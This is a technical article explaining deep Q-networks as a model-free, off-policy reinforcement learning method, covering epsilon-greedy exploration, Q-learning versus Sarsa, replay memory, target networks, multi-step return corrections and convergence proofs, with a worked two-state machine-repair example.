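# Deep Q-networks as a model-free, off-policy method: learning a greedy policy from epsilon-greedy experience

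## Background: rewards, action values and exploration

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a program that learns by trial and error how much future reward each available action is likely to bring. It makes these estimates with a neural network, and it became well known when researchers at Google DeepMind trained it to play Atari video games. DQN is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a decision-maker (the agent) improves its behaviour using numerical rewards rather than examples of correct answers.

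DQN is a model-free, off-policy method. It is model-free because it learns from sampled experience without estimating the rules by which its environment produces new situations and rewards. It is off-policy because it learns about one way of behaving while it behaves in another. DQN learns about an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, but during training it sometimes acts at random. This difference affects whether learning stays stable and how much damage an agent can do while it explores.

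### A decision problem with two states

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, and the agent chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, a single number, and moves to the next state. One such step is called a transition. By the Markov property, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

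Take a workshop machine that is either in good condition or worn. Each day the agent either runs it or repairs it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 12 | Good or worn, with probability one half each |
| Good | Repair | −2 | Good |
| Worn | Run | 3 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | −2 | Good |

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always run" is a policy, and so is "run the machine when it is good and repair it when it is worn". To compare policies we need a measure of long-run success, and the usual one is the return, a weighted sum of all rewards from time t onwards:

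```
G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + ...
```

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The machine example uses γ = 0.8, so a reward of 12 tomorrow is worth 9.6 today. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum of discounted rewards stays finite even if the task never ends. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a final reward of 1 with γ = 0.99, which is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. In the machine example, the workshop would then have a one-in-five chance of closing each day, so the agent should plan about five days ahead.

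The choice of γ can change which policy is best. With γ = 0, only today's reward matters, so an agent would never repair a worn machine, because running it gives a reward of 3 and repairing it gives −2. With γ = 0.8, repairing it is better, as the next calculation shows.

### Action values

The action value, or Q-value, of an action under a policy π is the expected return from taking that action now and following π afterwards:

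```
Q_π(s, a) = E[ G_t | s_t = s, a_t = a, then follow π ]
```

Here E stands for the average over everything random in the environment and in the policy. Under "always run", running a worn machine brings in 3 every day forever, so its discounted sum is 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15. Under the same policy, the value x of running a good machine satisfies x = 12 + 0.8 × (½x + ½ × 15), which gives x = 30. Repairing a worn machine once and then always running it is therefore worth −2 + 0.8 × 30 = 22.

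"Always run" never repairs anything, but the value of repairing under that policy is still well defined. It is 22, compared with 15 for running, so comparing the two values is enough to find an improvement to the policy. This is the main reason for assigning values to actions and not just to states. An agent with only state values would also need to know where each action leads before it could choose one. Murphy introduces the Q function to solve this problem.

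The optimal action value, written Q∗(s, a), is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

```
Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_a' Q∗(s', a') ]
```

Here r is the immediate reward, s' is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. The equation uses the maximum because Q∗ assumes the best possible behaviour after the first action, so the next state is worth as much as its best action. For an ordinary policy π, the equation instead averages the values of the next actions, weighting each by its probability under π.

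In the workshop, the solution is 40 for running a good machine, 30 for repairing a good one, 27 for running a worn one and 30 for repairing a worn one. For example, repairing a worn machine gives −2 + 0.8 × max(40, 30) = 30. The best policy is to run the machine while it is good and repair it as soon as it is worn.

Anyone who has the table of rewards and transitions can solve these equations directly. A model-free agent doesn't have that table or try to reconstruct it, so it has to estimate the action values from the transitions it sees, one at a time.

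### Why the agent has to try actions that look worse

The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value. It exploits what the agent has learned so far, but it can also lock in an early mistake.

Suppose the agent begins with a worn machine and every estimate at zero. It tries a repair, which costs 2. Because its estimates for the good state are still zero, the repair gets no credit for the later rewards it makes possible, and its estimate drops to about −2. The agent then runs the machine until it wears out again, runs it once more while worn, and receives 3. From then on, running the worn machine has a higher estimate than repairing it, so a greedy agent runs it every day. The estimate for running climbs to 15, which is correct for that routine. The estimate for repairing stays near −2, although the optimal value is 30.

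More time doesn't help here, because the agent can learn about repairs only by making another one, and the greedy policy never chooses to. The agent can stay wrong about repairs forever, even though all the data it collects match its predictions.

So the agent has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that its current estimates rank lower. The simplest scheme is the epsilon-greedy policy. With probability ε the agent picks uniformly at random among all K actions, and otherwise it takes the greedy action. Since the random pick can also land on the greedy action, the probabilities (assuming no ties) are:

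```
greedy action:        1 − ε + ε/K
each other action:    ε/K
```

With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. In the workshop, it would repair a worn machine about one day in twenty even while its estimated value for running the machine was higher. Some profitable days would follow each repair, so the estimated value of repairing would start to rise.

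Epsilon-greedy is a crude rule because it ignores the size of the gap between the value estimates. In an example by Murphy, it chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, both when their estimates are 9 and 1 and when they are 5.1 and 4.9. An agent with a fixed ε also keeps exploring after it has nothing left to learn, which lowers its return. In the workshop, an agent that follows the best policy but explores with ε = 0.1 has an expected return of about 38 from a good machine, compared with 40 without exploration. Lowering ε towards zero over time removes this loss.

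### Two update rules that differ in one term

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan proposed a close relative in 1994, which now goes by the name of Sarsa. In their simplest form both methods keep a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action, and both change one entry after each transition. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s':

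```
Q-learning:  Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a' Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa:       Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s', a')        − Q(s, a) ]
```

In the Sarsa rule, a' is the action the agent actually takes in s'. The name is an acronym for the five items the update uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

Q-learning uses the highest action value available in the next state, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the next action taken. The two rules are otherwise the same. In both, the target is the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, which is zero if s' ends the task, as when a game is over. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. Using another estimate from the same table in the target is called bootstrapping.

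A single transition shows how the Q-learning and Sarsa updates differ. Suppose the table already holds the optimal values and α = 0.1. The agent repairs a worn machine, pays 2 and ends up with a good machine. Its next action, chosen at random, is to repair the good machine, which wastes money. The Q-learning target is −2 + 0.8 × 40 = 30, equal to the current estimate, so nothing changes. The Sarsa target is −2 + 0.8 × 30 = 22, so the estimate falls from 30 to 29.2. If the agent had run the good machine instead, the two targets would have been equal, because they differ only when the next action is not greedy.

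Over many transitions these small disagreements add up to different tables. Q-learning aims at the optimal values, whatever exploration the agent does. Sarsa aims at the values of the policy that the agent is following, random actions included. The action values for the workshop, under three policies, are:

| State and action | Always run | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, run | 30 | 38.5 | 40 |
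| Good, repair | 22 | 28.4 | 30 |
| Worn, run | 15 | 25.6 | 27 |
| Worn, repair | 22 | 28.4 | 30 |

With ε fixed at 0.1, Sarsa estimates the middle column and Q-learning the right-hand one. The middle values are correct for an agent that keeps exploring. The right-hand values are too high for that agent but correct for one that will stop exploring. Here the actions have the same order in both columns, so both methods give the same greedy policy. The order can differ when a single random action can greatly reduce the total reward.

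The target policy is the one the agent learns about, and the behaviour policy is the one that chooses its actions and so produces its data. McGill University's *Lecture 20* defines off-policy learning as learning the value of a target policy from experience generated by a behaviour policy, and gives the example of a greedy target policy with an exploratory behaviour policy. Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration is off-policy in this sense, whereas Sarsa is on-policy because it evaluates the same policy that produces the data.

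The general requirement for off-policy learning, which McGill University calls coverage, is that the behaviour policy must at least sometimes take every action that the target policy might take. The stuck agent in the workshop failed because it never made repairs, so it had no experience of them for any update rule to use. Murphy notes that the actions can otherwise come from any kind of policy, including human demonstrations. Since a Q-learning update needs only s, a, r and s', the agent can still use an old transition after its policy has changed.

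### From a table to a neural network

The workshop table has four entries, but a table for a task in which the state is an image would be impossibly large. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^7056 possible versions, a number almost 17,000 digits long. Most of these images would never occur in a real task, but those that do are still far too many to list.

A table of action values cannot generalize between states, which is a bigger problem than the memory it needs. Each entry changes only when the agent visits exactly that state and takes exactly that action. Two screens of a video game that differ in one pixel have separate entries, so experience with one does not improve the estimates for the other. An agent playing from images would nearly always see a new image, for which its estimates would still be at their starting values.

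Images also make it harder to define the state. A single frame of a ball game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the frame alone lacks the Markov property. The simplest remedy Murphy describes is frame stacking, which treats the last few frames together as the state. This restores some of the missing information but makes the number of possible states even larger.

Function approximation avoids this problem by replacing the table with a function that has a limited number of adjustable parameters and computes an action value for any state, including new ones. In deep reinforcement learning, that function is a neural network with many layers. It can take the image as input and output one number for each action, which the agent compares as it would compare entries in a table. To learn from a transition, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly so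 that the output for the chosen action moves towards the target.

Since the same weights produce every estimate, each update also changes the values of states the agent did not visit. This makes learning from images feasible, because experience with one screen carries over to similar ones. However, it also means that an update can shift the target it was meant to approach. For example, the target for repairing a worn machine includes the value of running a good one. Raising the value of repairing the worn machine would leave the value of running the good one unchanged in a table, but can change it in a network.

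## How DQN learns about one policy while following another

DQN applies the Q-learning rule to a neural network and adds mechanisms to cope with training targets that change as the network learns. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the first version on seven Atari games, using samples drawn from a replay memory, a store of past transitions. It outscored earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

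In 2015 the DeepMind researchers published an extended version in *Nature*, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. It covered 49 games and added a target network, a periodically updated copy of the Q-network that supplies the learning targets. "DQN" now usually refers to the 2015 algorithm.

### The algorithm line by line

In the listing below, θ stands for the weights of the Q-network and θ⁻ for the weights of the target network. The notes on the right mark where each policy is used.

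```
1  start with random weights θ and set θ⁻ = θ
2  at each time step, in state s:
3     with probability ε pick a random action a,        behaviour policy
      otherwise pick the a with the highest Q(s, a; θ)
4     execute a, observe reward r and next state s'     behaviour policy
5     store (s, a, r, s') in the replay memory          behaviour policy
6     draw a random minibatch of stored transitions     past behaviour policies
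7     for each, set y = r + γ max_a' Q(s', a'; θ⁻),     greedy target policy
      or y = r if s' ended the game
8     take a gradient step on θ that reduces            both
      (y − Q(s, a; θ))²
9     every C steps, set θ⁻ = θ                         neither
```

Lines 3 to 5 produce the data. The state s is a stack of the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. Since the network has one output per action, a single pass gives all the action values. Some earlier designs also took the action as an input and needed a separate pass for each action. The games in the 2013 paper had between 4 and 18 actions.

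Line 6 picks transitions uniformly from the memory. The agent chose each stored action using the epsilon-greedy policy it was following at the time, so one minibatch can contain actions from many past policies.

Line 7 applies the greedy target policy by taking the maximum over actions in s'. It calculates the target as if the agent acted greedily from s' onwards, whatever the agent did there. The stored transition doesn't include the action the agent took in s'.

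Line 8 is where the two policies meet. The loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets, is:

```
L(θ) = E_(s,a)~ρ [ (y − Q(s, a; θ))² ]
```

Here ρ is what Mnih and colleagues call the behaviour distribution, meaning how often each pair of state and action turns up in the training data. The behaviour policy affects the loss through ρ, which sets how much each pair counts. The greedy policy affects it through y, the number that each estimate moves towards. The gradient step treats y as a constant. Leaving out a factor of 2, it changes the weights as follows:

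```
θ ← θ + α (y − Q(s, a; θ)) ∇_θ Q(s, a; θ)
```

The gradient ∇_θ Q(s, a; θ) is the direction in weight space that raises the output Q(s, a; θ) fastest. The weights move in that direction if the target is above the estimate, and in the opposite direction if it is below. Only the output for the action taken has a target and contributes an error, but the other outputs for that state usually shift as well.

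### The target network is not the target policy

The target policy is easy to confuse with the target network. The target policy is the policy being learned about, which in DQN is always the greedy one. The target network is a set of old weights that the algorithm uses to compute y. A greedy target policy and a target network don't require each other. Tabular Q-learning has a greedy target policy but no target network, and so does the algorithm listed in the 2013 paper, which computes its targets with the current weights. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a target network to Sarsa, whose target policy is not greedy.

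The target network keeps the targets fixed between copies. Suppose its values for three actions in the next state are 2, 3 and 1, and a few hundred gradient steps have since raised the current network's second value from 3 to 3.4. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target stays at 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97 until the next copy. Without a separate network, it would have risen to 4.366, and any further increase in that value would raise it again.

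The algorithm therefore has two greedy policies between copies. The agent acts on the current weights, while the maximum in line 7 uses the old ones. Their best actions can differ until the next copy makes the weights the same again.

### The settings and the exploration schedule

| Setting | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 7 | 49 |
| Training length | 10 million frames | 50 million frames |
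| ε in training | 1.0 to 0.1 over the first million frames, then 0.1 | same |
| Replay memory | latest million frames | same |
| Minibatch | 32 transitions | same |
| Target network | none | copied every 10,000 updates |
| ε in evaluation | 0.05 | same |

These are the frames the agent sees. The emulator, the program that runs the games, repeats each chosen action for several of its own frames, usually four.

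During the first million frames, ε falls in a straight line:

```
ε = 1 − 0.9 × (frames so far / 1,000,000)
```

The agent therefore begins by acting entirely at random, and halfway through ε's decline it still acts at random 55% of the time. When the memory first fills up, more than half of the actions in it are random. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* that a memory of N transitions from an epsilon-greedy policy holds εN random actions on average. With ε at 0.1, that is 100,000 in a memory of one million.

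DQN also takes only one gradient step for every four actions. Fedus and colleagues use this ratio to calculate that the weights change 250,000 times while a transition is in the memory. Each update samples 32 transitions, so the algorithm uses each stored transition about eight times on average before discarding it.

The researchers kept ε at 0.05 during testing, so the published scores measure a slightly random policy, not the greedy one that DQN learns about. At 15 decisions a second, the agent picks an action at random about 45 times a minute. They kept this randomness because the emulator is deterministic. A fully greedy agent that started from the same screen would play the same game every time, and a good score could reflect one lucky sequence.

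The rewards also differed between training and testing. During training, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so that one learning rate would suit all the games. The action values therefore estimate something closer to a discounted count of scoring events than to the game's score, and the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones.

### One update in numbers

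Take the transition from above, with r = 1, γ = 0.99 and next-state values of 2, 3 and 1. The current estimate for the action taken is, say, 3.5. These are the targets under three rules:

| Rule | Value used for the next state | Target |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | highest value, 3 | 3.97 |
| Sarsa, if the next action is the one valued 1 | 1 | 1.99 |
| Average over an epsilon-greedy policy, ε = 0.1 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 | 3.871 |

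The 2 in the last row is the mean of the three values, because a random pick is equally likely to be any of them.

From the same experience, DQN raises the estimate of 3.5 and Sarsa lowers it. Over many visits, though, Sarsa's targets average 3.871, so the lasting difference between the two methods in this state is 0.099, which is the average return lost to one step of epsilon-greedy exploration.

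### What "model-free" means and what it costs

Mnih and colleagues call DQN model-free because no part of it predicts the next screen or the next reward. The network outputs only a value for each action, which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow.

Because DQN has no model of its environment, it cannot look ahead before it acts. A chess program can simulate a move and the possible replies, then compare the resulting positions. DQN makes one pass through its network and takes the action with the highest output. An Atari emulator could in principle show exactly what would follow from each action, since it can run forward from a saved state, but DQN never uses it that way.

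A model also makes it easier to adapt when the task changes. Suppose the price of a repair in the workshop rises from 2 to 20. An agent with the table of rewards and transitions can change one entry, solve the equations again and find that it should stop repairing worn machines. A repair is now worth at most −20 + 0.8 × 30 = 4, while running the worn machine is worth 15. A model-free agent still has a stored estimate of 30 for the repair, so it keeps paying for repairs until enough new transitions have lowered that estimate. Meanwhile, a replay memory keeps supplying transitions recorded at the old price.

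### Whether a replay memory counts as a model

The boundary between model-free and model-based methods is less clear than the definition suggests. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, define a model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. A replay memory does this for any state-action pair it contains. The stored result is exact if the environment is deterministic; otherwise, repeated entries for a pair approximate the outcome probabilities. For example, after a hundred days of running a workshop machine that starts each day in good condition, about half of the stored transitions would end with the machine worn.

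They then write out a generic model-based algorithm in which the agent interacts with the environment, updates its model, and uses samples from the model to improve its policy. DQN fits this outline if storing a transition counts as updating the model and drawing a minibatch counts as sampling from it. It would even count as planning, which they define as using more computation, but no new data, to improve predictions or behaviour. In a small maze, they compared Q-learning with replay against an agent that had learned a neural network model of the maze. Both got better at a similar rate as the number of updates per real step increased.

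Van Hasselt and colleagues also point out that a replay memory, unlike a learned model, can't predict what follows a state it doesn't contain. In a rich environment, the agent's current state is almost never in the memory. Even if it were, the memory would usually contain only the one continuation that happened. DQN therefore can't use its memory to search forward from the current state. Such a search helped in their experiment in another maze. A Q-learning agent that used a learned model to search a fixed number of steps ahead before each move finished 100 episodes in fewer steps than ordinary Q-learning did.

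Replay can compete with a learned model as a source of training samples. SimPLe, a 2019 method, learned to predict Atari screens and trained its policy only on the predictions. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared it on 26 games with Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combines DQN with several later improvements. After retuning for small amounts of data, Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead after 100,000, or roughly two hours of play. Rainbow used 3.2 million replayed samples, while SimPLe used 15.2 million generated ones. Because the comparison is between two complete agents, it doesn't isolate the effect of the learned model. Agents that search ahead with a learned model, such as EfficientZero in 2021, have since scored much higher with the same amount of play.

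DQN can still reasonably be called model-free, because it never predicts anything about a transition it has not seen. The comparison with a model explains why DQN can learn more from old data with more computation, unlike a method that discards each transition after one use.

### Why replay requires off-policy learning

Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for using a replay memory. Reusing each transition makes better use of the data. Random sampling breaks up runs of nearly identical screens, which make updates inefficient. And the memory averages the training data over many past policies, which weakens the feedback loop between the network's estimates and the data it trains on. If moving left currently has the highest estimated value, for example, an agent without a replay memory trains mostly on data from the left-hand side of the screen, and a small change in the estimates can suddenly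 shift that data to the right.

The drawback is that most of the replayed data come from policies the agent no longer follows, and an on-policy method can't use such data directly. Suppose we stored the next action as well and applied the Sarsa rule to the memory. In the numerical example, transitions from the very start of training, when every action was random, would have an average target of 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, while the correct target for the current epsilon-greedy policy is 3.871. Sarsa would therefore estimate the values of a mixture of old policies, most of them worse than the current one, which is why Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning.

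Q-learning can use the old transitions without any adjustment. The usual tool for learning from another policy's data is the importance weight, the probability of an action under the target policy π divided by its probability under the behaviour policy μ:

```
ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)
```

(This ρ is a ratio, not the behaviour distribution in the loss.) Multiplying each sample by its weight makes an average over the behaviour policy's data equal, in expectation, to an average under the target policy.

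DQN's one-step target needs no reweighting. The only logged decision in it is the action a in state s, and because the target estimates the value of that specific action, it doesn't matter how likely either policy was to choose it. Given that action, the reward and next state depend only on the environment. For the next decision, the target uses the maximum over the network's outputs instead of a logged action. The same reasoning applies to Soft Actor-Critic, a later off-policy method whose target policy is random rather than greedy. As *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) explains, Soft Actor-Critic's one-step target can use transitions from any policy because the current policy enters only through an average over actions in the next state. Replacing DQN's maximum with such an average would give the 3.871 in the table above, even from old data.

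DQN's individual targets are correct without importance-sampling weights, but the agent still trains on the states that the behaviour policy visits. With a table, this is harmless as long as every state-action pair continues to be visited. With a network, the most visited states have the greatest influence on the shared parameters, and the mismatch between these states and those the greedy policy would visit is one of the factors that can cause divergence. Van Hasselt and colleagues stress that correcting the return and correcting the distribution of states are separate problems.

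### Why longer targets need a correction

A one-step target passes information back slowly. If a reward arrives ten steps after the action that earned it, the news has to travel through ten separate estimates. An n-step target speeds this up by adding n observed rewards before it uses an estimate:

```
y = r_0 + γ r_1 + ... + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γ^n max_a' Q(s_n, a'; θ⁻)
```

The rewards r_1 to r_(n−1) depend on the actions the agent took after the first one. The behaviour policy chose those actions, so the target no longer reflects the greedy policy alone.

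In the workshop, suppose the agent repairs a worn machine and then, by random choice, repairs the good machine as well. With the optimal estimates, the one-step target for the first repair is −2 + 0.8 × 40 = 30, the correct value. The two-step target is −2 + 0.8 × (−2) + 0.64 × 40 = 22, which is too low because it includes the effect of the unnecessary second repair. If the agent runs the good machine instead, the two-step target averages 30, so with ε = 0.1 the overall average is 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 22 = 29.6. The error is small here, but it grows with n. With a very large n, the target becomes the ordinary return of the behaviour policy, 28.4.

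Longer sequences are less likely to be entirely greedy. With ε = 0.1 and 18 actions, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 0.9 + 0.1/18, or about 0.906. The probability of ten greedy actions in a row is 0.906¹⁰, or about 0.37. An 11-step target contains ten decisions after the first, so nearly two-thirds of such targets include at least one non-greedy action. For data from the middle of the exploration schedule, when ε was 0.55, the probability of ten greedy actions falls below one in a thousand. The true probabilities of ten greedy actions are probably lower, because an action that was greedy when the agent stored it may not be greedy for the current network.

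### Corrected returns

Importance weights can fix the bias in principle. For the greedy policy, each greedy action in the example has a weight of 1/0.906, or 1.10, and every other action has a weight of zero. Over ten decisions, the product of the weights is 2.7 for the 37% of sequences that are entirely greedy and zero for the rest, so it averages 1, as it should. Over fifty decisions, only one sequence in 143 is entirely greedy, and its weight is 143. The estimate is still right on average, but nearly all updates are zero and the rest are very large. *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) notes that the variance of such products can even be infinite.

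They write the main alternatives as one formula. It starts from the current estimate and adds the surprises along the stored sequence, each multiplied by a product of coefficients c:

```
target = Q(s_0, a_0) + Σ_k γ^k (c_1 c_2 ... c_k) δ_k

δ_k = r_k + γ Σ_a π(a | s_(k+1)) Q(s_(k+1), a) − Q(s_k, a_k)
```

For k = 0 the product is 1, so stopping there gives the one-step target. The coefficients, or traces, control how much of the later experience counts. A trace of zero cuts off everything after it.

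| Method | Trace for each later action |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | π / μ |
| Tree-backup | λ π |
| Watkins's Q(λ) | λ if the action is greedy, otherwise 0 |
| Retrace | λ × min(1, π / μ) |

The number λ, between 0 and 1, fades out longer returns, and λ = 1 means no fading.

Watkins's Q(λ), from 1989, uses the observed rewards up to the first non-greedy action and the maximum Q-value from there on. In the workshop example, it would leave out everything after the pointless second repair and return to the correct target of 30. However, exploration often cuts this run of observed rewards short. With 18 actions and ε = 0.1, an average of between nine and ten greedy actions come before the first non-greedy one. At ε = 0.55 the average is about one, so the method does little more than one-step Q-learning on early data.

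Tree-backup multiplies the trace by the target policy's probability for each action taken. This is safe with any data, but it shortens returns even when no correction is needed. For example, if the behaviour and target policies are the same epsilon-greedy policy with ε = 0.1, ten greedy actions still reduce the trace to 0.37.

Retrace, proposed by Munos and colleagues, caps each importance weight at 1, so the product of the weights cannot explode, and it stays at 1 when the two policies agree. It is most useful when the target policy is not yet fully greedy. If the target policy has ε = 0.1 and the data were collected at ε = 0.5, a greedy action has a ratio of about 1.7, which the cap reduces to 1. A non-greedy action has a ratio of 0.2, so Retrace keeps a fifth of the later information, while Watkins's method would keep none. With a fully greedy target policy, the two methods are identical.

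Munos and colleagues proved, under some technical conditions, that tabular Retrace converges to the optimal values as long as the target policy gradually becomes greedy, even if the behaviour policy never does. As a special case, this gave the first proof that Watkins's Q(λ) converges, which had been an open problem for 27 years. They also changed DQN to replay short sequences and tested it on 60 Atari games. Retrace had the best score on 30 games and Tree-backup on 15, and both learned much faster than one-step Q-learning early in training.

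Capping also has a drawback. According to *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021), once a method cuts a trace because of one action, later actions can't restore it. In the example above, several greedy actions with ratios of 1.7 would more than make up for one ratio of 0.2 if they weren't capped. The paper proposes traces that depend on the whole sequence so far and proves that a family of such methods converges.

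### Why many agents leave out the correction

The original DQN avoids the problem by using one-step targets. One practical reason for this choice, according to *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), is that λ-returns are hard to combine with a replay memory. Many of DQN's successors use n-step targets without correcting them. Rainbow uses n = 3, and *SACn* (2025) explains that a small n limits the problem. A three-step target includes two decisions after the first, and with ε = 0.1 and 18 actions, both are greedy 82% of the time in fresh data. The data-efficient Rainbow that van Hasselt and colleagues used had n = 20, and under the same assumptions all 19 later decisions are greedy only 15% of the time.

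Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton write that when an agent uses uncorrected n-step returns with n above 1, it is unclear which policy's values it is estimating. Fedus and colleagues call uncorrected returns theoretically unjustified for off-policy data, but in their experiments these returns were what allowed DQN to benefit from a larger replay memory.

Kozuno, Tang and colleagues (2021) offer a partial explanation in *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning*. They studied Peng's Q(λ), which averages uncorrected n-step returns over all lengths. If the behaviour policy never changes, the method converges to the values of the best policy available to an agent that must follow the behaviour policy a fraction λ of the time. If the behaviour policy slowly follows the greedy policy, as it roughly does when an agent collects its own data, the method reaches an optimal policy. The proof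 is for exact tables and doesn't cover the plain n-step return, but it suggests why the bias does less damage in practice than one might expect from the workshop example.

Experiments disagree about whether a correction helps. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton tested DQN-style agents on mountain car, a small task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses one point per time step. Over 100 runs, one-step Sarsa averaged −829 per episode with importance weights and −309 without them. The weighted version was better only in the first 50 episodes. I suspect large weights are the cause. With three actions and ε = 0.1, an action that was exploratory when taken but has since become greedy gets a weight of 28.

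A newer result favours correction. In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the full agent, which used 16-step targets with an off-policy correction, had an interquartile mean score (the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters) of 2.79. Without the correction, 16-step targets scored 1.75, still well above the 1.05 for one-step targets. The two studies used different corrections on very different tasks. I would give the newer one more weight for large agents, because the mountain car study mainly shows that unbounded importance weights can do harm.

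Uncorrected targets are still common. *Gated Q-learning* (2026) describes them as the usual choice for DQN-type agents with large memories, and *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* trains on stored sequences without correction, despite the resulting bias, which depends on the sequences' age. In *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem and Ghogho (2026) keep the n-step target but change the loss. Poor logged actions mostly make targets too low, so their loss weights errors four times as heavily when the target is above the estimate as when it is below. On 27 simulated manipulation and navigation tasks, this method was competitive overall with a recent algorithm for learning over long horizons, and it needed neither importance weights nor a record of the behaviour policy's probabilities.

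## What can be proved about convergence and divergence

One-step Q-learning with a table of estimates provably converges to the optimal action values, whatever exploratory policy collects the data. No comparable theorem covers DQN as people normally run it. The closest proofs either apply to a modified algorithm or assume that the network starts near the solution, and some very small examples show why they need these restrictions.

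### The tabular theorem

Chris Watkins and Peter Dayan published the full proof for Q-learning in 1992. It applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each entry of the table must satisfy:

```
α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + ... = ∞
α_1² + α_2² + α_3² + ... < ∞
```

The estimates then converge to Q∗ with probability 1. *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026), which restates the theorem, adds that the greedy policy is optimal from some point onwards. The infinite sum lets an estimate move any distance from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the random fluctuations die out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, so the estimates would keep fluctuating around the correct values whenever outcomes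 are random.

The core of the proof is a property of the Bellman optimality equation. Write T for the operation that replaces every entry of a table by the right-hand side of that equation:

```
(TQ)(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_a' Q(s', a') ]
```

Take two tables that differ by at most 40 in any entry. Their highest values in any given state also differ by at most 40. Averaging over next states can't increase that difference, and the discount factor then shrinks it:

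```
max |TQ_1 − TQ_2| ≤ γ max |Q_1 − Q_2|
```

An operation with this property is called a contraction. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) explains that, by the Banach fixed-point theorem, a contraction T leaves exactly one table unchanged, and applying T repeatedly converges to that table from any starting point. For the Bellman equation, that table is Q∗.

In the workshop, a table of zeros has a largest error of 40. One application of T gives 12 for running a good machine, 3 for running a worn one, and −2 for repairing either. The largest error is now 32, which is 0.8 × 40. After 15 applications it is at most 1.41, less than half the gap of 3 between repairing and running a worn machine, so the greedy policy must be right by then, though it is already right after two.

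Q-learning works from single transitions, whose targets average out to TQ. If d(s, a) is the share of steps on which the agent takes action a in state s, the average change per step is:

```
average change in Q(s, a) = α d(s, a) [ (TQ)(s, a) − Q(s, a) ]
```

The behaviour policy appears only in d, which affects how fast each entry moves but not the value it moves toward. The theorem therefore requires only coverage from the policy.

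Epsilon-greedy exploration can still be slow to cover rare state-action pairs. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) uses a contraction factor of 1 − p(1 − γ) in its proof, where p is the share of the rarest state-action pair. An agent that follows the best workshop policy with ε = 0.1 runs a worn machine on only one day in 60, which makes the factor 0.9967 instead of 0.8.

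According to Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, the early proofs also made the step size depend on how often the agent had visited each state-action pair, which hardly anyone does in practice. Later proofs dropped the visit counts but assumed a fixed behaviour policy. Liu and colleagues removed both restrictions for a smooth policy similar to epsilon-greedy and showed how quickly the expected squared error falls. Gopalan and Thoppe, in a later version of their paper titled *Does DQN Learn?*, proved that tabular Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration still converges to Q∗ when it uses DQN's additions, a target network and an idealised replay memory.

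### Sarsa and fading exploration

Sarsa's values include the cost of exploring. To reach the optimal values it needs exploration that fades away without ever quite stopping.

Satinder Singh and colleagues proved this in 2000. Their condition is called GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". It requires that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often and that its policy become greedy in the limit. The schedule ε = 1/n on the nth visit to a state works. With two actions, the agent then takes the non-greedy one about seven times in the first million visits, and the expected total grows without limit. With ε = 1/n², the expected total over all time is only 0.82, so an agent could easily never try the better action.

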